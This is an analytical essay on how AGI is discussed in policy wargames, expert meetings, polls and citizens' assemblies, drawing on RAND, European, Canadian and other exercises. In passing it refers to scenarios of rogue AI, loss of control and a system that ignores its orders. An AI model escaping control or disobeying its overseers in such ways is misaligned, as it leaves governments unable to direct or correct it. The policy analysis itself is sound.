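Smith and colleagues' attendance figures for the four runs add up to 50 places, of which current or former government officials filled 17 and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had only one official among its 12 members. The results therefore reflect how analysts think as much as how governments would act. RAND also drew many of its guests from people who already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so an official who considers AGI a distraction would have been less likely to attend.

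RAND's designers emphasised the loss of control over AI because the harm could be so large. Players who asked for ways to counterattack a rogue AI were responding to a scenario that included one. Their request is useful to anyone planning for that situation, but it isn't evidence that the situation is likely.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the misuse of AI to create biological threats. Players disagreed about whether AI only strengthens existing threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning. A health minister who thinks AGI is a fantasy could still support that, because it would also help detect natural outbreaks.

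In the more troubling Cyber Surprise game, players learn that China has developed a powerful AI system for cyber operations, then face attacks that China may or may not have carried out. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's summary of *Infinite Potential*'s cyber results from six sessions in 2025, reports that many players wanted aggressive countermeasures, including sabotage of the Chinese system, because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Yet they had little reliable information about that system or about how far comparable American models had progressed. If the summary is accurate, talking about AGI as a race can make people more willing to take risks when they know little about either side's capabilities.

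RAND invited business and civil-society leaders, researchers and former officials to other games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games in its Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society scenarios, with players from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. They also found no easy way to keep up with China while preventing unrest at home, because faster AI adoption could make unrest worse and slower adoption could reduce the United States' economic and political influence.

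These games had different plots as well as different participants, so we can't tell from them whether a more varied group talks more about jobs and less about China. Almost anyone would talk about jobs in a game about an economic crisis. RAND would have to give the same scenario to different kinds of groups to find out how much the choice of people matters.

Two further RAND reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, cover 26 and 17 games respectively. Their dates overlap with the economic report's, and the loss-of-control report also includes the Business and Civil Society scenario, so adding the totals would probably count some games more than once.

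Officials can get stuck on definitions even when nobody mentions AGI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

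Canada tried a longer format in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a full-day exercise. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments immediately start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios. It is reasonable to start an assessment based on preliminary findings, but they are a poor basis for detailed rules.

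These exercises are better at revealing missing information and plans than at showing which plans would work. Players who ask for a faster way to identify an attacker may not make better decisions when they have one. Smith and colleagues propose to test this by rerunning the same scenario and giving players some of the abilities that earlier groups asked for. They also want players to criticise response plans written in advance. That would be a much better test than asking people what they wish they had.

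### Meetings without a crisis

In September 2025 about 80 people from government, research and industry met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The organisers were the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and the Future of Life Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) names two members of Congress who took part, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats. (Its introductory page describes a different event, on AI and biology, apparently because of an editing mistake.)

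The speakers didn't agree on a definition. One described AGI as a supply of mental labour limited only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies permanently unsure what was true. A third used the term for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. A finance ministry would have most reason to worry about unlimited mental labour, an intelligence agency about deception, and a regulator of AI companies about automated research. Officials from all three could discuss "AGI" in a meeting and leave with different ideas of what they had decided.

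The participants still agreed that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive strengthened the case for planning, and that abilities such as working alone for long periods were more useful to policymakers than scores on academic tests. They also doubted that a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AGI was feasible. The Federation then drew up options such as independent testing, regular war games, confidential channels for companies to report incidents, and a central office to coordinate the government's work on advanced AI.

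The Two Moonshots players found agreement much harder, perhaps because they had to make a choice. Almost everyone can support better testing, but people disagree when they have to decide whether to slow down an American company while China continues. A list of no-regret measures is a good place to start, but participants who produce only that may have avoided the subject they most needed to discuss.

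In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) address that conflict by arguing that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. People need a way of living with AI that leaves them meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers need to be stable enough with one another to build that way of living. This gives each side a reason to care about the other's concern. Governments that expect an attack will skip safety tests, so people focused on safety need stability. Those focused on China also need human control, because a country gains little from a powerful system that ignores its orders.

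The proposal is a sensible way to begin, but opponents could accept both aims and still disagree about nearly every policy. For example, they would have to decide whether people keep meaningful control if officials approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour without reading them. The proposal is also less useful to people who think AGI is mainly a marketing term, because they dispute whether to plan around transformative AI at all.

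RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview with David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, raises a good objection to spending too long on definitions. Mueller says, "We're not particularly wedded to a specific definition of AGI." He and Frelinger advise the United States to focus on avoiding war and disaster during the development of advanced AI, instead of treating it as a race with one winner. They think most of this advice applies whether the result is a single general system or something else with similar abilities. If so, they can leave the definition loose, though a labour ministry needs a more precise one to decide whom to compensate.

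### What Asilomar left undecided

Some meetings start from a much more distant future. *A user's guide to the end of the world*, a Royal Bank of Canada article, describes a gathering of technologists, academics and executives in spring 2024 at Asilomar, on the California coast. They asked how society should prepare if AGI could perform every human task within a decade. The article organises their discussion into 12 themes, including supply chains, democracy and the meaning of life. Every theme except the last ends with a short statement of what society needs.

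RBC's most useful advice is to discuss AGI in terms of today's and tomorrow's realities, because governments and the public care most about the present. The article doesn't always follow this advice. It mentions two figures that would be of little use to a town councillor: a forecast that AI will do 80% of jobs within a generation, and an optimistic estimate that AGI's benefits could be worth $124 quadrillion, more than a thousand times the world's current annual output.

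None of the 11 statements of need sets a deadline or names an organisation to do the work. Biologists achieved more at the same place in 1975, when they met to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. They sorted experiments by risk and matched each level with safety precautions, and American research guidelines built on this work the following year. Their task was easier in one respect, because they were planning or already doing the experiments themselves. People discussing AGI could get closer to that kind of result by choosing a smaller question, such as which tests a hospital should require before it lets AI order medicines.

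RBC also leaves out who organised the meeting and who attended, so readers can't tell whether the themes reflect the concerns of a wide group or of people who invest in AI.

### How to ask the public

Participants in many of these discussions treat the public as something for officials to manage. In two of the Robot Insurgency games, players talked about preventing panic and persuading people to help. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. The groups agreed only that the government should have a plan for what to tell the public.

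RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger over AI and jobs. The players thought the hostile messages, though unconvincing, succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. The report recommends treating public trust as a national security priority and lists retraining, AI education and credible safety commitments from companies among the ways to earn it.

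Those measures may be worthwhile, but the players were acting as policymakers, so the games are evidence of what the players believe about the public. Only surveys or conversations can show what the public believes. It is also risky to treat distrust mainly as a weakness that China could exploit. A translator who fears losing her work to AI may understand the situation well, but officials who see her fear as a security problem may not listen to her reasons.

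American workers expect AI to be able to do much less of their work by 2030 than Anthropic's staff expect, so a speaker who assumes AGI by 2030 will start from a belief most of the audience doesn't share. But speakers needn't avoid discussing catastrophe for fear of distracting people from immediate harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect.

A survey about AGI has to say what AGI means, because respondents may otherwise picture anything from a chatbot to a robot army. A pollster could ask any of these questions:

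- Should the government ban the development of AGI?
- Should the government ban the development of AI that could do nearly any office job as well as a person?
- Should the government ban the development of AI far more capable than any human until scientists agree that it is safe?

Someone could answer no to the question about office work and yes to the one about AI beyond human ability without contradicting themselves. The last question also mentions safety, which probably makes a ban easier to support. A campaign group and an AI company could each pick a question that suited it and truthfully report that the public agreed with it. Anyone who quotes such a poll should therefore give the exact wording, date, sample and sponsor. Even AI researchers gave dates decades apart when AI Impacts asked them about tasks and about occupations.

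Researchers can measure the effect of a term by assigning the wording at random. They might ask one group about "AGI" and another about "AI that could do nearly any office job as well as a person", and leave the rest of the survey unchanged. The groups have to be large. If about half of people support a ban, detecting a five-point difference with 80% reliability takes roughly 1,600 people for each wording. With 500 people for each, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

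Even a well-worded survey mostly records first reactions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they had time and good information. Organisers survey a random sample of the population. The participants then read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. For a poll on AGI, Shane Legg and Arvind Narayanan could both check the briefing material, since each would notice omissions the other missed.

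A comparison group is important because AI changes so fast. Suppose support for licensing advanced AI rises from 40% to 55% among the participants. If a dangerous new model appears in the news during the same weeks, support might also rise from 40% to 46% among people who took no part. The discussions would then account for about nine of the 15 points.

A citizens' assembly goes further and makes recommendations. Ireland set one up in 2016, with 99 randomly chosen members and a judge as chair. After five weekends on abortion, 64% of the members voted to recommend allowing it for any reason. A parliamentary committee considered their recommendations, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had a specific question to vote on, and parliament had agreed to respond.

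AGI would be a harder subject. Irish people had argued about abortion for decades and knew what it was, while members of an AGI assembly would hear experts disagree about whether AGI could exist by 2036. They couldn't settle that by voting, but they could decide what would be fair if AGI did arrive by then, since experts have no special authority on questions of fairness. For example, they could decide whether to support everyone or only people who had lost their jobs, and how much risk the country should accept in exchange for faster medical research.

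Assemblies also have weaknesses. People with young children or irregular shifts are more likely to decline an invitation, so organisers need to pay for their time and childcare. A moderator can steer a group without meaning to. If the government ignores the result without giving reasons, it may lose more trust than if it had never held the assembly.

### Rules for a better discussion

People should begin by saying what they mean by AGI and which of RAND's three stages they are discussing. For example, the chair could write on the board, "AI that can do nearly all desk work at an expert's standard, and that most large employers use". The Two Moonshots games suggest that the choice of definition or stage can change the advice, and the European games show that a similar problem arises even with a familiar word like "crisis". If the recommendation stays the same under every definition anyone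 present cares about, as Frelinger and Mueller believe theirs does, the group can move on.

Forecasts should be given as ranges, with their sources. Participants at the Capitol cautioned against basing policy on any single date, since earlier predictions of AGI had been unreliable. A chair can ask what the group would recommend if AGI came in three, ten or thirty years. If the answer is the same each time, the group doesn't need to agree on a date.

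It also helps to separate factual disagreements from disagreements about values. Evidence could in principle show who launched the attack in the Robot Insurgency games, but it could not settle how much of a lead over China the Two Moonshots players should give up for a safer world. In a factual dispute, each person can say what evidence would change their mind. A dispute about values calls for a compromise or a vote, and technical experts should have no more votes than anyone else. Many disputes involve both, so a group may have to split a question into its factual and value parts before answering it.

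Speakers should say who pays them and what they stand to gain. The donors behind the Robot Insurgency report included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have funded much work on the dangers of AI. RAND names them and states that donors have no influence over its findings. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Capitol meeting and, a month later, published its call to prohibit superintelligence. Readers should know about this funding, though it doesn't make the conclusions wrong, and they should also know that Legg works for Google DeepMind. Governments have interests too. In the European games, criminals were misusing a model from a company the state had funded, so acting against the company meant the state had to admit its own mistake.

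Disclosing who said what can make people less frank. The Capitol meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. An official can then admit that her agency isn't ready, but readers can't tell whether praise for a policy came from a company that would profit from it. Organisers could at least publish how many participants worked for AI companies, governments, universities and other groups without identifying anyone.

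Organisers should invite people from outside AI, both for fairness and for their practical knowledge. In the Robot Insurgency games, players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which infrastructure that was, so they used a general government list. A hospital manager or a water engineer could have told them which systems can safely go offline and for how long. People from outside AI may also see less need for AGI as a concept, which would be worth hearing before a plan depends on that concept.

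Finally, a discussion should end with a deadline, a trigger for acting or reconsidering, and someone responsible for a decision. The officials in the European games wanted thresholds agreed in advance because they had just seen what happened without them. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, 2025) offers a model for the European Union: an official report on preparing for AGI, ideally finished within six months, explicit about uncertainty and presented to the European Council, where national leaders meet. Six months leaves little time for a citizens' assembly, but the leaders could ask for one on the questions of value the report identifies.

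### An example: "AGI will arrive by 2030 and end most jobs"

People could easily argue about this sentence for a whole evening. It leaves out what AGI is, how quickly employers would use it, and what anyone should do. The table splits it into separate claims and adds the ones a listener would have to guess.

| What the speaker said or implied | A version people can debate | How to make progress |
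|---|---|---|
| "AGI will arrive by 2030" | By the end of 2030, a company will sell affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work | Compare forecasts, and test products against professionals |
| Employers will use it quickly | Within three years of going on sale, it will be doing at least half of all desk work | Measure how much work AI does, and ask employers what holds them back |
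| It will "end most jobs" | In 2035, fewer than half as many people will have paid jobs as in 2026 | Follow employment figures, including new kinds of jobs |
| This would be a disaster | Losing paid work would be bad for people even if their incomes stayed the same | Ask people what work gives them besides money |
| Somebody should act now | By 2028, parliament should approve extra income support that starts if employment falls by 5% within a year | Estimate the cost, compare alternatives and vote |

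Readers can accept some of these and reject others. The AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, using a definition close to the one in the table, which implies a lower chance by 2030. Legg and the panel could both be right, because his much earlier date is for minimal AGI, which doesn't require a machine to outperform top professionals.

The claim about jobs is also stronger than it sounds. Suppose 60 of every 100 jobs consist of desk work and AI eliminates 80% of those. That removes 48 jobs, which would be a catastrophe for many families but still isn't most jobs. To show that more than half would go, the speaker would have to explain why AI would eliminate an even larger share of desk jobs, why robots would take over physical work too, or why other businesses would fail as laid-off office workers cut their spending. Any new jobs would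 make that threshold harder to reach.

Separating the claims also helps people find where they disagree. Suppose Anna gives a 60% chance that the AI will be on sale by 2030, a 50% chance that employers will then adopt it that quickly, and a 50% chance that most jobs will disappear by 2035 if they do. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance that all three will happen. Ben's figures are 15%, 50% and 20%, which give 1.5%. Anna's overall estimate is ten times Ben's, but they agree about how fast employers would adopt the AI, so discussing adoption would waste their time. Most of their difference comes from what they expect AI to be able to do by 2030, and the rest from what they expect to happen to people whose work it takes over.

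Anna and Ben could both vote for the income support even if they settle neither question. The payments may never start if Ben is right about jobs, but parliament will already have approved them if Anna is right.
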